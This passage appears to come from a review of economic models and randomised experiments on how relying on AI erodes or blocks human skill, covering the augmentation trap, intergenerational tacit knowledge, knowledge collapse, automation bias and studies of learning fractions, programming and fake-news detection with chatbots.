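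Making organisations liable for more of the harm would give them more reason to maintain skill. But the organisation with the strongest checker already bears all of the harm, and it still catches only 21.5% of errors when the checker first fails. Liability may therefore not be enough if society wants a guaranteed level of human checking during outages.

An organisation could meet a standard without keeping more skilled people. It could buy a second checker, postpone decisions, suspend the service until the checker is back, or tolerate more false alarms. If reviewers may wrongly flag 20% of sound work instead of 5%, the staff who had the strongest checker catch 50.6% of errors when it fails, without extra training. They would also hold up four times as much sound work, which a software team might accept for a week but a hospital might not.

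### When people matter only if the AI fails

In Gan and Gan's model, reviewers help even when the checker is working properly. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, by contrast, the worker is less productive than the AI and gets in its way whenever the AI is working properly. A firm that keeps the worker involved therefore loses output today and gains only if the AI later fails and the worker has to take over.

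The model has two periods. The firm chooses how much of the work to route through the worker, which the paper calls *engagement*. When the AI works and the worker is not engaged, the worker's skill erodes. When the worker is engaged, the worker learns in proportion to:

π × (1 − π)

Here π is the probability that the AI fails, so its reliability is 1 − π. The two are multiplied because workers are assumed to learn both from seeing the AI do the job well and from doing it themselves when it fails, so they learn nothing if the AI always fails or never does. Learning therefore disappears as the AI approaches perfect reliability. The product π(1 − π) is 0.25 if the AI fails half the time, 0.09 if it fails 10% of the time and about 0.01 if it fails 1% of the time.

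In this mathematical form of Bainbridge's irony, a more reliable AI makes it harder to keep skill from declining and gives the firm less reason to try, because the firm will rarely need the worker. With the rates of learning and erosion from one of the paper's examples, the firm must route 57% of the work through the worker to hold skill steady if the AI fails 45% of the time, 86% if it fails 10% of the time, and 98% if it fails 1% of the time.

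The firm aims for a particular level of skill in the second period and engages each worker just enough to reach it, where that is possible. It engages the least skilled workers most, because they have the most to learn and building their skills costs the firm least. It does not engage workers who would stay above the target anyway, and their skills erode. The firm lowers its target when it expects the AI to fail less often in the future.

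In this model, an AI that does better work but fails just as often does not change the target level of skill, because the worker's skill matters only during failures. In Gan and Gan's model, by contrast, a checker that finds more errors reduces investment in skill even if it fails just as often. So whether a better AI discourages investment in skill depends partly on what people contribute while it is running. This conclusion can change when workers can leave for a rival, because a firm may then engage them in order to attract them.

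The paper assumes a formula for learning and tests several alternatives. The engagement needed to hold skill steady would still rise with the AI's reliability if people learned only by doing the job when the AI failed, but not if they learned only by watching it work well. The model also assumes that workers who are at least as good as the AI never lose any skill. It therefore leaves out experts who lose skill through lack of practice, which is the concern in studies of veteran staff.

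### Adoption that is rational but leaves output lower

An AI that never breaks down can still leave people less productive. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models someone who decides how heavily a worker uses AI, knowing that AI use raises output immediately but that the worker will practise less and gradually lose skill.

Output in their model is:

output = (1 − u) × S + (α + βS − γu) × u

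Here u is the intensity of AI use, from 0 to 1, and S is the worker's skill. α represents the output AI adds regardless of skill, β represents the output it adds that grows with skill, and γ makes the returns to AI use diminish as use increases. In the example below, skill settles at 1 − u, so a worker who never used AI would reach their full potential of 1.

A simple example shows how adoption can be rational and still lower output in the long run. If α, β and γ are all 1, the formula becomes S + u − u². Suppose skill closes the gap to its long-run level at a rate of 30% a year, and the worker discounts the future at 10% a year. The manager in the last column plans only about three years ahead and discounts at 33% a year.

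| Calculated from Caosun and Aral's equations | No AI | Worker decides | Manager decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of AI use | 0 | 0.125 | 0.26 |
| Output on adoption | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| Skill in the long run | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Output in the long run | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Total value to the worker, discounted at 10% | 10.00 | 10.16 | 9.97 |

If the worker decides, output rises by 11% at first, drops below its original level after about seven years, and ends up nearly 2% lower than it started. The worker is still right to adopt AI, because the early gains are worth more than the later losses. Caosun and Aral call this outcome "steady-state loss" and note that the long-run shortfall is typically small.

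The manager uses AI about twice as heavily, because much of the loss will come after the manager has moved on. Output rises by 19% at first, but the worker is worse off overall than without AI. Caosun and Aral call this the *augmentation trap*. In the model, workers who decide for themselves never fall into it, because they could always choose not to use AI. The trap occurs only when someone who cares less about the worker's future skill makes the decision. With slightly different numbers, a manager with a three-year horizon would choose an AI-use intensity of 0.26, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 0.14.

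The worker may also value skill for reasons the firm ignores, such as being able to find another job. The firm can then cause the trap even if it plans as far ahead as the worker. In practice, workers can also be impatient if their next promotion depends on this quarter's output.

When AI can do most of the job without much expertise from the user, it can widen the skill gap within a team. Juniors gain the most from it, so they use it heavily, lose skill and rely on it more. Experienced staff gain little, so they use it sparingly and keep improving. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, where full skill is 5, workers who start below about 1.67 eventually lose all their skill, while those who start above it reach 5. The threshold is higher when the manager has a shorter horizon, so a small change in incentives can determine whether a junior reaches full skill or loses it all.

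In this model, warning people about the loss would not prevent it, because the person deciding already knows about it. Caosun and Aral suggest judging managers partly by how skilled their staff are several years later. They also suggest making output depend more on the worker's judgement, for instance by having junior lawyers draft their own analysis before they see the AI's. This slows the work somewhat, so a manager with a short horizon is unlikely to choose it.

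These results depend on the assumption that using AI always reduces skill. Caosun and Aral acknowledge that AI can sometimes teach, and that a programmer who forgets the details of a language may get better at designing systems. In those cases adoption could raise both output and skill. They also assume that the AI's abilities stay fixed, although a better AI could do the whole job well enough that the lost skill no longer lowers output. Finally, they assume that people who go back to working without AI regain half of the lost skill in about 2.3 years. This figure follows from the 30% rate they chose for illustration.

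Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, replicates the April 2026 version of Caosun and Aral's model, which they have since revised, and extends it to a firm with junior and senior staff.

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) also finds that more AI assistance lowers skill in the long run. Its model treats AI as a perfect substitute for the worker's effort, so workers make less effort and their skills decline. But productivity declines only under certain conditions, one of which is that the loss from deskilling outweighs what the AI adds. Lower skill alone therefore does not show that a firm was wrong to adopt AI.

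## Models of skill across generations and whole economies

The models described so far follow a single organisation, which may be able to hire outsiders if its own staff lose a skill. Other models cover what happens when many firms or individuals make the same choice at once, or when the choice harms people who have not started work yet. Their numbers, like those in the single-firm models, mostly illustrate a mechanism.

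### Novices who cannot pay for their training

Experts cannot fully write down much of what they know, so others learn this *tacit* knowledge by working alongside them. A chief of surgery complained to the researcher Matthew Beane that new surgeons had only watched the procedures that robots now help perform, and said that watching was not enough to learn them.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which people spend the first half of their careers as novices and the second half as experts. Experts can give their routine work, such as reviewing documents at a law firm, to novices or machines. Novices who do this work learn some of the expert's skill by seeing how the expert works.

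Novices accept low wages to work with a good expert because the skills they learn on the job will raise their later earnings. Some would even pay for the chance, but they have no savings, and nobody will lend them the money because a lender cannot repossess tacit knowledge if they default. Their wage therefore cannot fall below zero, and the expert is not paid the full value of the training. The expert may then replace a novice with a machine even when the novice would have gained more from the job than the expert saves.

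In a 2026 revision of the model, each expert has time for only one project and only the most skilled experts run one. Every novice ends up with the skill of the expert they worked for, so output grows between generations by a factor of:

(novices per expert)^θ

Here θ measures how far the best experts are ahead of the rest. If each expert takes on four novices, the top quarter of experts can train the whole next generation. If automation cuts that to three, the top third have to teach, and some novices learn from weaker experts than before. Every novice still has a job, so the change would not show up in employment figures.

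In the table, θ is set to 0.5, and automation is assumed to raise output by 20% immediately. Growth is set much faster than in a real economy to make the effect easy to see.

| Calculated from Ide's equations | No further automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Novices per expert | 4 | 3 |
| Output at first | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Output one generation later | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Output two generations later | 4.00 | 3.60 |
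| Output three generations later | 8.00 | 6.24 |

Experts who adopt automation gain, and people who start work two generations later lose. Ide shows that automation lowers total welfare if society gives enough weight to later generations.

The 2025 version of the paper includes a rough estimate for the United States, where output per person has grown by about 2% a year. Automating 5% of entry-level tasks would lower that growth rate by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30% would lower it by about 0.35. Using other economists' forecasts of the immediate gains, Ide calculates that output in the 30% case would be 7% higher after ten years than it would have been without automation. That gain would disappear after about 35 years, and after a century output would be nearly 20% lower than without automation.

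These figures depend heavily on θ and on the share of growth that comes from people learning existing skills from each other. A lower published estimate of θ reduces the loss in the 30% case from 0.35 points to about 0.1. Ide sets the share at 65%. He takes the midpoint of two estimates for technology that spreads between countries, then doubles it on the assumption that learning within a country matters equally. He says the exercise is neither a formal calibration nor a forecast, and it leaves out any new junior jobs or innovation that AI might bring. The main text of the revised paper no longer includes the estimate.

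Automation can also improve training. If it saves the best experts enough time, they can run more projects and take on more novices in total. Automating tasks from which novices learn nothing does not harm their training, and AI that creates new work for novices speeds up their learning. Ide thinks displacement has mattered more than these effects so far.

In the 2025 version, AI that advises experts helps those who learned too little when they were young, but novices who expect such help later have less reason to learn now.

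Ide suggests looking at whom juniors work with, as well as how many have jobs. A government could subsidise junior positions under skilled mentors, or tax or limit tools that automate entry-level work. He cites Oyer, who found that economists who entered a weak job market started at lower-ranked institutions and were still less productive researchers long afterwards. This supports the idea that a first job shapes later skill, but AI played no part in the outcomes Oyer studied.

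### More juniors, but fewer future seniors

Employment figures are misleading in another way in Catrinescu's model, which follows the junior and senior staff of one firm. The firm's tasks range from those people can fully write down to those that rely on tacit knowledge. AI first covers the tasks that can be written down, then gradually takes on more of the others, largely because its supplier learns from all of its customers.

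At first, the firm needs fewer juniors. Catrinescu sets the gain from AI at 49% for juniors, who do the written-down tasks, and at 19% for seniors, who do the tasks that rely on tacit knowledge. In every version of the model where the number of juniors reaches a low point, the low point is in 2027.

After that, AI covers more of the work that used to need a senior, and the firm gives this work to juniors with AI at about a third of the cost. The junior share of the staff rises from 58% to 66% by 2035, or to 75% if the firm also captures its own seniors' judgement in the tool. From the hiring figures alone, someone might conclude that the shortage of junior jobs had ended.

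Juniors in this model become seniors only by practising tasks that AI does not cover, and fewer of those tasks remain each year. They used to start with easy work and move up to hard work, but AI now does the easy work. The firm therefore has to give juniors some of the hard work from the start and hold them responsible for it, or it will stop producing its own seniors.

The firm loses no output until 2032, when it no longer has enough senior staff for the work that AI cannot do. The loss reaches 1.5% by 2035 and 9% by 2050. The firm's capacity for work that AI does not cover shrinks much more, by 41% to 79% over the same period, and so does its ability to adapt when the work changes.

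These dates are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. Catrinescu sets the pace of AI adoption in advance and describes the speed at which tacit knowledge gets written down as the model's "least identified parameter". The model matches the direction of a recent fall in young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI, but so would a simpler model in which firms need fewer juniors. Unlike the simpler model, it predicts that junior hiring will recover while fewer juniors become experts, but nobody can check that yet.

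Catrinescu also assumes that the tacit knowledge in AI tools comes from people who practise without them, so widespread use of the tools gradually cuts off the supply of that knowledge. The main evidence is the decline of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Its answers helped train the first language models. Users posted more than 200,000 new questions a month at the site's peak in 2014, but 3,862 in December 2025 and about 1,400 in July 2026.

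### When people stop adding to shared knowledge

A programmer who asks an AI instead of Stack Overflow gets a quicker answer but leaves no public answer for the next person. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) study this problem for a whole society in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) summarises and criticises their model.

In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which a society builds up slowly and shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. Each makes the other more valuable. When people make the effort to work something out, they learn about their own situation and also add a little to general knowledge. They have no reason to consider the second benefit, because almost all of it goes to others.

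When AI gives people good personalised advice, they put less effort into learning about their own situation and so add less to general knowledge. As general knowledge shrinks, that effort benefits them less, so they make even less of it. In the worst case, general knowledge disappears even though everybody still gets high-quality advice.

This collapse can happen if two conditions hold:

1. AI replaces what people would have learned about their own situation but adds nothing to general knowledge.
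2. People cut back their own effort sharply when good advice is available. Economists would say that their effort is sufficiently *elastic*.

General knowledge would survive if people kept investigating almost as much as before, because they would keep adding to it. Poor advice would not make it collapse either, because people would still have to find things out for themselves.

In one model, more accurate AI can leave people worse off in the long run. A government would then have a reason to limit the accuracy of personalised advice, but that limit would be hard to defend to anyone who needs the advice today. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* describes the model's proposed remedy as politically infeasible and instead favours improving how society pools knowledge that people have validated.

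The critique also points out that nobody has measured how elastic people's effort is, although the whole result depends on it. It also questions the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. An AI that discovered and published reliable new findings could replace some of what people no longer contribute, although someone would still have to check the results. It adds that people have raised similar alarms about earlier technologies, which is a reason for caution but does not identify a flaw in the model.

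Stack Overflow data give the model only limited support. The decline in questions began before language models existed, as search engines and documentation improved. Fewer new questions do not show that programmers know less. They might already have answered most of the common questions, or share what they learn elsewhere.

### Two stable outcomes and a misleading average

People also take up AI because they see it working for others. In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, Lambiotte (2026) models a population in which each person works either with or without AI. Work without AI is worth the person's skill, which ranges from 0 to 1, and work with AI is worth a fixed amount, b, for everyone. Skill grows towards 1 while people work without AI and declines towards 0 while they use it.

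From time to time, each person looks at a randomly chosen peer. If the peer works the other way, the person may copy them, and is more likely to do so if the peer's work is worth more. In the simplest version of the model, the share of people who use AI, x, then changes in proportion to:

x × (1 − x) × (b − average skill of those working without AI)

AI use therefore spreads when AI-assisted work is worth more than the average work of people who still work without AI. AI users' own skill is not in the formula because nobody can observe it while they are using AI.

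The population can settle into a state where everyone works without AI and is an expert, or one where everyone relies on AI and has no skill left. Both states are stable over a wide range of values of b, and in that range the starting point determines which one the population reaches.

Moving from the second state back to the first is difficult. A population of experts adopts AI only if b rises above 1, the value of expert work. Once everyone relies on AI, a person who tries to work without it starts with almost no skill and gets poor results. Few others copy that person, who may return to AI before relearning much. With Lambiotte's default settings, the population goes back to working without AI only if b falls below 0.32. A temporary advantage for AI, such as low prices, can therefore leave people dependent on it long after the advantage has gone.

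If people relearn twice as fast, the threshold for going back to working without AI rises from 0.32 to 0.49, so a smaller loss in AI's value is enough to make them switch. How fast they lost the skill does not affect this threshold. This is an argument for making retraining faster in professions that already depend on AI.

Lambiotte also finds that two populations with the same level of AI use and the same average skill can end up in opposite states. In the example below, AI-assisted work is worth 0.6 in both populations.

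| Calculated from Lambiotte's equations and default settings | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people using AI | 60% | 60% |
| Average skill | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Skill of those working without AI | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Skill of those using AI | 0 | 0.4 |
| Eventual outcome | Nobody uses AI | Everybody relies on AI |

In population A, people who work without AI do better than those who use it, so AI users start to copy them. In population B, people who work without AI do worse, so they switch to AI before practice can improve their skill much. A professional body that tested all its members and published only the average score would see no difference between the two populations.

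Unaided skill would have to be reported separately for people who rely on AI and people who do not. According to Lambiotte, an average for each group is still not enough, because the spread of skill among people who work without AI also affects the outcome. The least skilled of them tend to switch to AI first, which raises the average of those who remain.

The model leaves out several things that could change the result. This basic version assumes that AI is equally useful to everyone, whereas an expert may get more out of it than a beginner. It also assumes that people do not foresee losing their skills, that no employer or regulator makes them practise, and that people can see how good each other's work is. But a lost ability to check may stay hidden for years, as the accountants at AccComp showed, so people who work without AI might be much better at finding errors and still attract no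 imitators.

### Reversing the loss and testing the models

The four models differ in what people lose and in what it would take to get it back.

| Model | What is lost | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Ide | Tacit skill that the next generation would have learned from the best experts | Giving novices access to those experts again, while enough of them are still working |
| Catrinescu | A firm's supply of future seniors and its capacity for work AI does not cover | Assigning hard work to juniors, or hiring seniors trained elsewhere |
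| Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar | General knowledge that everyone shares | Getting people to contribute again, or pooling what they contribute more effectively |
| Lambiotte | The skill of individuals who rely on AI | A large fall in the value of AI, or much faster relearning |

In the revised version of Ide's model, restoring the old number of novices per expert would restore the old rate of growth, but output would stay below the level it would otherwise have reached. The 2025 version is more pessimistic because it has two possible outcomes. If a society starts with enough tacit knowledge, novices are eager to learn and knowledge keeps growing. Below a threshold, novices have little to learn and demand higher wages, so experts use more machines and each generation knows less than the one before. In one of Ide's examples the threshold is 2.04, so a society that starts at 2.09 keeps growing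 and one that starts at 1.99 stagnates. If cheap machines had pushed knowledge below the threshold, raising their price to its old level would not restore the lost knowledge.

Tacit knowledge can be hard to recover once it is lost. Ide cites research by MacKenzie and Spinardi on British and Soviet nuclear weapons, which concluded that losing one generation of skilled engineers could make redeveloping the weapons more like inventing them again. Ordinary office skills are far more widespread, so a whole society is less likely to lose them completely.

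Each model can also be tested. To test Ide's, researchers would need to record which senior workers each junior works with before and after a firm adopts AI, then measure the juniors' unaided skill years later. His account would look wrong if juniors who had lost contact with the best experts became just as skilled, or if those experts used the time they saved to train more people.

Catrinescu's model predicts that junior hiring will recover after about 2027, but that fewer juniors will learn to do the work that AI cannot. If hiring recovers and juniors who did most of their work with AI still become capable seniors, the model's central assumption is false. If hiring does not recover, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model may only have the timing wrong.

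The most useful measurement for testing Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model would be how much less people investigate for themselves as AI advice improves. A small reduction would make a collapse of shared knowledge unlikely. To confirm the model, researchers would have to find a large reduction and also show that shared knowledge was getting worse and that AI was not making up for it.

Lambiotte's model could be tested soonest. If a widely used tool became much more expensive or less reliable, researchers could see whether its users went back to working without it and how quickly they recovered their skills. A quick return to unaided work would count against the model. Users who kept the tool might have lost the skills they needed to stop, or might just prefer working with AI, so researchers would have to test how well they performed without it.

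## Experiments that remove the AI or make it wrong

Most of the models above assume that people who rely on AI become less able to work without it. Researchers can test this by giving AI to a random group, taking it away after a while, and comparing the group's unaided performance with that of people who never had it. Because the groups are chosen at random, a clear difference between them is probably due to the AI. Researchers can also have people work with an AI that gives wrong answers and see how many people notice.

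### Ten minutes of help with fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which the researchers took the AI away. The participants were 1,222 Americans from an online research platform.

In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems in about 13 minutes. One group had a GPT-5 chatbot for the first 12 problems but not for the last three. The chatbot already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The control group did all 15 without AI. Participants could skip any problem, and they knew that wrong answers would not affect their pay. On the last three problems, people who had used AI solved 57% and the control group solved 74%.

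Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in this comparison. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to screen out people who could not do basic fractions, but people in the AI group could pass by copying the chatbot's answers. With this check and an attention check, they excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the AI group probably kept more people who were weak at fractions.

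In the second experiment, 667 people first solved three easy problems without help, and the researchers used those problems to decide whom to exclude. This time they excluded 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. They also gave the control group a panel of worked examples and removed it before the final problems, so that both groups lost a source of help. The gap between the groups shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the smaller figure is the more trustworthy estimate for fractions.

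The third experiment tested 201 people on reading comprehension, using practice questions for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The AI group answered five questions with the chatbot and then three without it.

| Final three problems, without AI | People analysed | Solved (AI group / control) | Skipped (AI group / control) | Gap in solving, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | 0.45 |
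| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 0.20 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 0.42 |

Skipped problems count as unsolved, and the AI group's extra skipping accounts for about half of each gap, though in the second experiment the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. Some people may have skipped a problem because they couldn't do it, but others had probably stopped trying. Liu and colleagues suggest that once people get used to instant answers, working by hand feels like more effort than before.

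The rest of the gap may reflect missed practice rather than lost skill. The control group had just done 11 or 12 fraction problems by hand and had seen the correct solution after each mistake, while many people in the AI group had copied answers. A third group that spent those ten minutes on something unrelated would help to separate the two explanations. If that group did as badly as the AI group, the AI would have deprived people of some practice without making them worse than they were at the start.

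### Asking for answers or for hints

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used the chatbot. The 61% who said they mainly got answers from it solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. The 12% who said they had not used the chatbot solved 89%.

Participants chose for themselves how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for hints may have done better because they were more capable or more interested to begin with, rather than because asking for hints protected them. Liu and colleagues therefore say that the differences are not necessarily causal. The groups had done about equally well on three easy problems at the start, but such a short test could miss differences that matter on harder problems.

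The results of the people who ignored the chatbot suggest that it did miss some. They solved 12 percentage points more of the final problems than the control group, which also worked without AI throughout, so avoiding AI can't explain the difference. They were probably better at fractions or more determined from the start, and the same could be true of the people who asked for hints.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested whether the kind of help matters by assigning it at random to nearly a thousand high-school students, who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a tutoring version or without AI. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4. According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, the school was in Turkey and the tutor gave hints without revealing the answer.

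Students with the ordinary chatbot got 48% better grades in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse grades once they had to work alone. Those with the tutor got 127% better grades in practice, but roughly the same grades as students without AI when working alone. The difference between the two groups' later grades is stronger evidence than the split in Liu and colleagues' experiment that the design of the AI affects how much people learn. The results also show that performance with AI can be a misleading measure of learning.

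### Learning a programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied the same problem in programmers. This is the trial mentioned earlier, in which those who had worked with AI scored lower on a quiz. Most of the 52 programmers had at least four years' experience, but none had used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could use a GPT-4o assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took the quiz without AI.

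The gap in quiz scores was 0.74 standard deviations, larger than any that Liu and colleagues found. Anthropic's averages differ by 17 percentage points, though the paper also reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15%. With only 26 people in each group, the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The AI group was not significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

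The AI group may have done particularly badly on questions about errors because they had less practice with them. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Shen and Tamkin think people learned from fixing these errors themselves. If they are right, an assistant that prevents mistakes also removes some of the practice people need to recognise the assistant's mistakes later. They had not planned this part of the analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the overall gap.

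Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
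| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked for explanations scored about as high as the group without AI (67%), or higher. But these groups are tiny, and again people chose how to use the assistant. The four who kept asking it to fix their code were the slowest and scored the lowest. They may have learned little because the assistant did the fixing, or they may have asked for so much help because they were already struggling. People seen in the recordings typing out the assistant's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it, so slowing people down may not help unless they also think about the code.

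In some trials, AI improved learning or had no detectable effect on it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a test without AI. Those who had previously had access to an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than those who had not, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had it. In another trial, by Fan and colleagues, 117 people wrote better essays with ChatGPT but showed no detectable difference in what they learned.

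These results are compatible with the others if learning depends on whether people still do the thinking. People can learn more from an assistant that explains something well than from struggling with a manual, but they learn little from one that just gives them the answer. Among the trials described here, only Bastani and colleagues' tested this by randomly assigning the kind of help, and their tutor mostly prevented harm rather than producing a gain like the one Contractor and Reyes found.

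### A month of help with spotting fake news

Checking AI output means judging whether something is right, which is closer to spotting fake news than to solving fractions. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), Rani, Danry and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab followed people trying to spot fake news over a month. They recruited 105 people and analysed the 67 who completed all three sessions and passed the attention checks.

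The sessions took place at the start, after two weeks and after four weeks. In each one, participants:

1. judged by themselves whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake;
2. discussed the same four items with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and judged them again;
3. judged four new items by themselves.

Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But accuracy on the new items afterwards fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the last. The whole decline was in recognising fakes, while accuracy on real news barely changed. If people had only become more willing to believe what they read, they would probably have got better at recognising real news. So by the end of the last session they seem to have been worse at telling real news from fake.

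The researchers measured this decline by comparing the test people took after using the chatbot in the first session with the one they took after using it in the last. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* incorrectly describes it as a decline compared with "before the study started". Accuracy at the beginning of each session, before people had talked to the chatbot that day, is a better measure of lasting ability. It fell by 6.8 points over the month, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so there may have been no decline.

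Rani and colleagues suggest that the larger drop came at least partly from short-term dependence or tiredness within the session, and that people recovered somewhat before the next one. They had no group that did the same task for a month without AI, so they could not tell how much people would have declined anyway, for example from boredom.

The same team's previous study, *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), tested 80 participants. Their accuracy rose from about 60% to 90% with the chatbot and returned to 60% on new items without it, so the help neither taught them anything lasting nor left them worse off. Shen and Tamkin cite similar results from office work. Wu and colleagues found that people wrote better with AI but did not keep the improvement in later tasks without it. Wiles and colleagues found the same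 for consultants who used AI for data science, and compared the AI to an "exoskeleton".

People may not notice how little they have learned. In the month-long study, 27% of participants came to believe the chatbot had taught them to spot fakes, even though average accuracy after using it was falling.

People whose chatbot asked them guiding questions tended to do better afterwards at spotting fakes by themselves (a correlation of 0.29), though the questions may not be the reason. They did slightly worse during the conversation, but that could be chance. Danry told MIT News that an AI that asks questions is better at getting people to learn than one that tells them the answer. But guiding questions correlated even more strongly (0.46) with accuracy before the conversations. The chatbot responded to what people wrote, so it may have asked more questions of people who were already good at the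 task. The researchers also looked at many strategies, and some would correlate with accuracy by luck.

### When the AI is present but wrong

All of these experiments measured people's unaided performance by removing the AI. In practice, a reviewer more often has an AI that is usually right and occasionally wrong. Researchers can recreate this situation by deliberately making the AI give bad advice.

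*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews such experiments with doctors. In one, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI. They gave the correct reading about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% to 46% of the time when it was wrong. This is a large drop for specialists, but it overstates the harm of wrong suggestions compared with having no AI, because the right suggestions probably helped the radiologists reach 80%.

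In another trial, physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by wrong advice from a language model. Evidently, doctors can know that AI makes mistakes and still fail to recognize one. Training was not enough to prevent these errors, but to find out whether it helped at all, researchers would have to compare trained physicians with untrained ones who saw the same advice. Sánchez regards the evidence that relying on AI harms performance as preliminary, because it comes from single studies or studies with weak designs.

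People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. In a randomised trial of diagnosis from written cases, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians with access must have left much of its ability unused. Telling people to be more sceptical of AI could therefore make some of them less accurate.

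In the best-known early experiment outside medicine, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 management consultants in 2023. AI helped consultants complete 12.2% more tasks on average, as Shen and Tamkin report. But on a problem the researchers had chosen because it was beyond the AI of the time, consultants who used AI did worse than those who worked without it. AI has since improved too much for the result to show which problems it gets wrong today, but the experiment still shows that the same tool could make the same kind of professional better at one task and worse at another.

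### Why these experiments measure automation bias

A radiologist who accepts an AI's wrong suggestion may still be able to read the mammogram alone. In that case, the error is an example of automation bias, which can appear the first time someone uses an AI. Losing a skill takes longer, and a one-session experiment allows almost no time for it.

A test in which the AI gives wrong answers would not show on its own whether people had lost their skill, even if they had used AI for years. The three hypothetical reviewers below each found 80% of errors before they started using AI.

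| Hypothetical share of errors found | Before using AI | A year later, without AI | A year later, with an AI that misses the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias only | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Lost skill only | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Both | 80% | 50% | 30% |

The first two reviewers do equally badly with the faulty AI. The first would perform normally again if someone switched it off, but the second would need to relearn the work. The firm has to test both without the AI to tell them apart, and it needs their earlier scores to know whether either has declined.

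The two problems may reinforce each other, in the kind of loop that Rinta-Kahila and colleagues described at AccComp. An experiment could show whether this happens by following the same people for months and testing them both without AI and with faulty AI, but none of the experiments described here did both.

Experiments also usually plant mistakes much more often than an AI makes them at work. People can learn to distrust an AI that is wrong in a third of cases, but they may reasonably stop checking one that is wrong once in a thousand, as Lange's argument about deference would allow. They might therefore catch an even smaller share of mistakes at work than in the experiments. But participants in an experiment know that nobody will come to harm, so they may check less carefully than they would with a real patient.

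### Longer use, higher stakes and recovery

Liu and colleagues' participants used AI for less than 15 minutes and took the final test immediately afterwards. Shen and Tamkin's participants had it for at most 35 minutes, and Rani and colleagues' participants had it for part of three 40-minute sessions. Such short experiments can't show how large the effects would be over a career. The harm might build up with daily use, or it might fade as people learn which tasks to do themselves. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework did worse on a later test. This suggests that some effects outlast a single session, although these students, too, were learning something new.

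None of these experiments took people already expert at a task, had some of them use AI for months, and measured whether they got worse at the task. Shen and Tamkin's programmers were experienced, but they were beginners with Trio. The experiments are therefore better evidence about failing to learn a skill than about losing one. So far, the evidence on experts who have used AI for months comes mainly from observing them at work, where AI use isn't randomly assigned.

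The participants also had little reason to care about the result. Liu and colleagues paid them a flat fee of a few dollars, and Shen and Tamkin paid $150 and told people to finish as quickly as they could. An engineer who will have to maintain the code for years has more reason to understand it, though a deadline may have the same effect as Shen and Tamkin's instructions.

The tools also differ from those used at work. All of these participants had to ask a chatbot for help, and some learned from working out what to ask. Many programmers now use agents that carry out a whole task from a single instruction. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with agents, but they did not test this.

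A longer experiment would be hard to run, partly because people in the control group may use AI anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it, and about 25% still did in the second, after explicit warnings. The researchers solved this by moving to another platform and recording participants' screens, which is easier for an hour than for a year. An employer introducing AI one team at a time could avoid much of the problem by randomly choosing which teams get it first and testing everyone without AI before and after.

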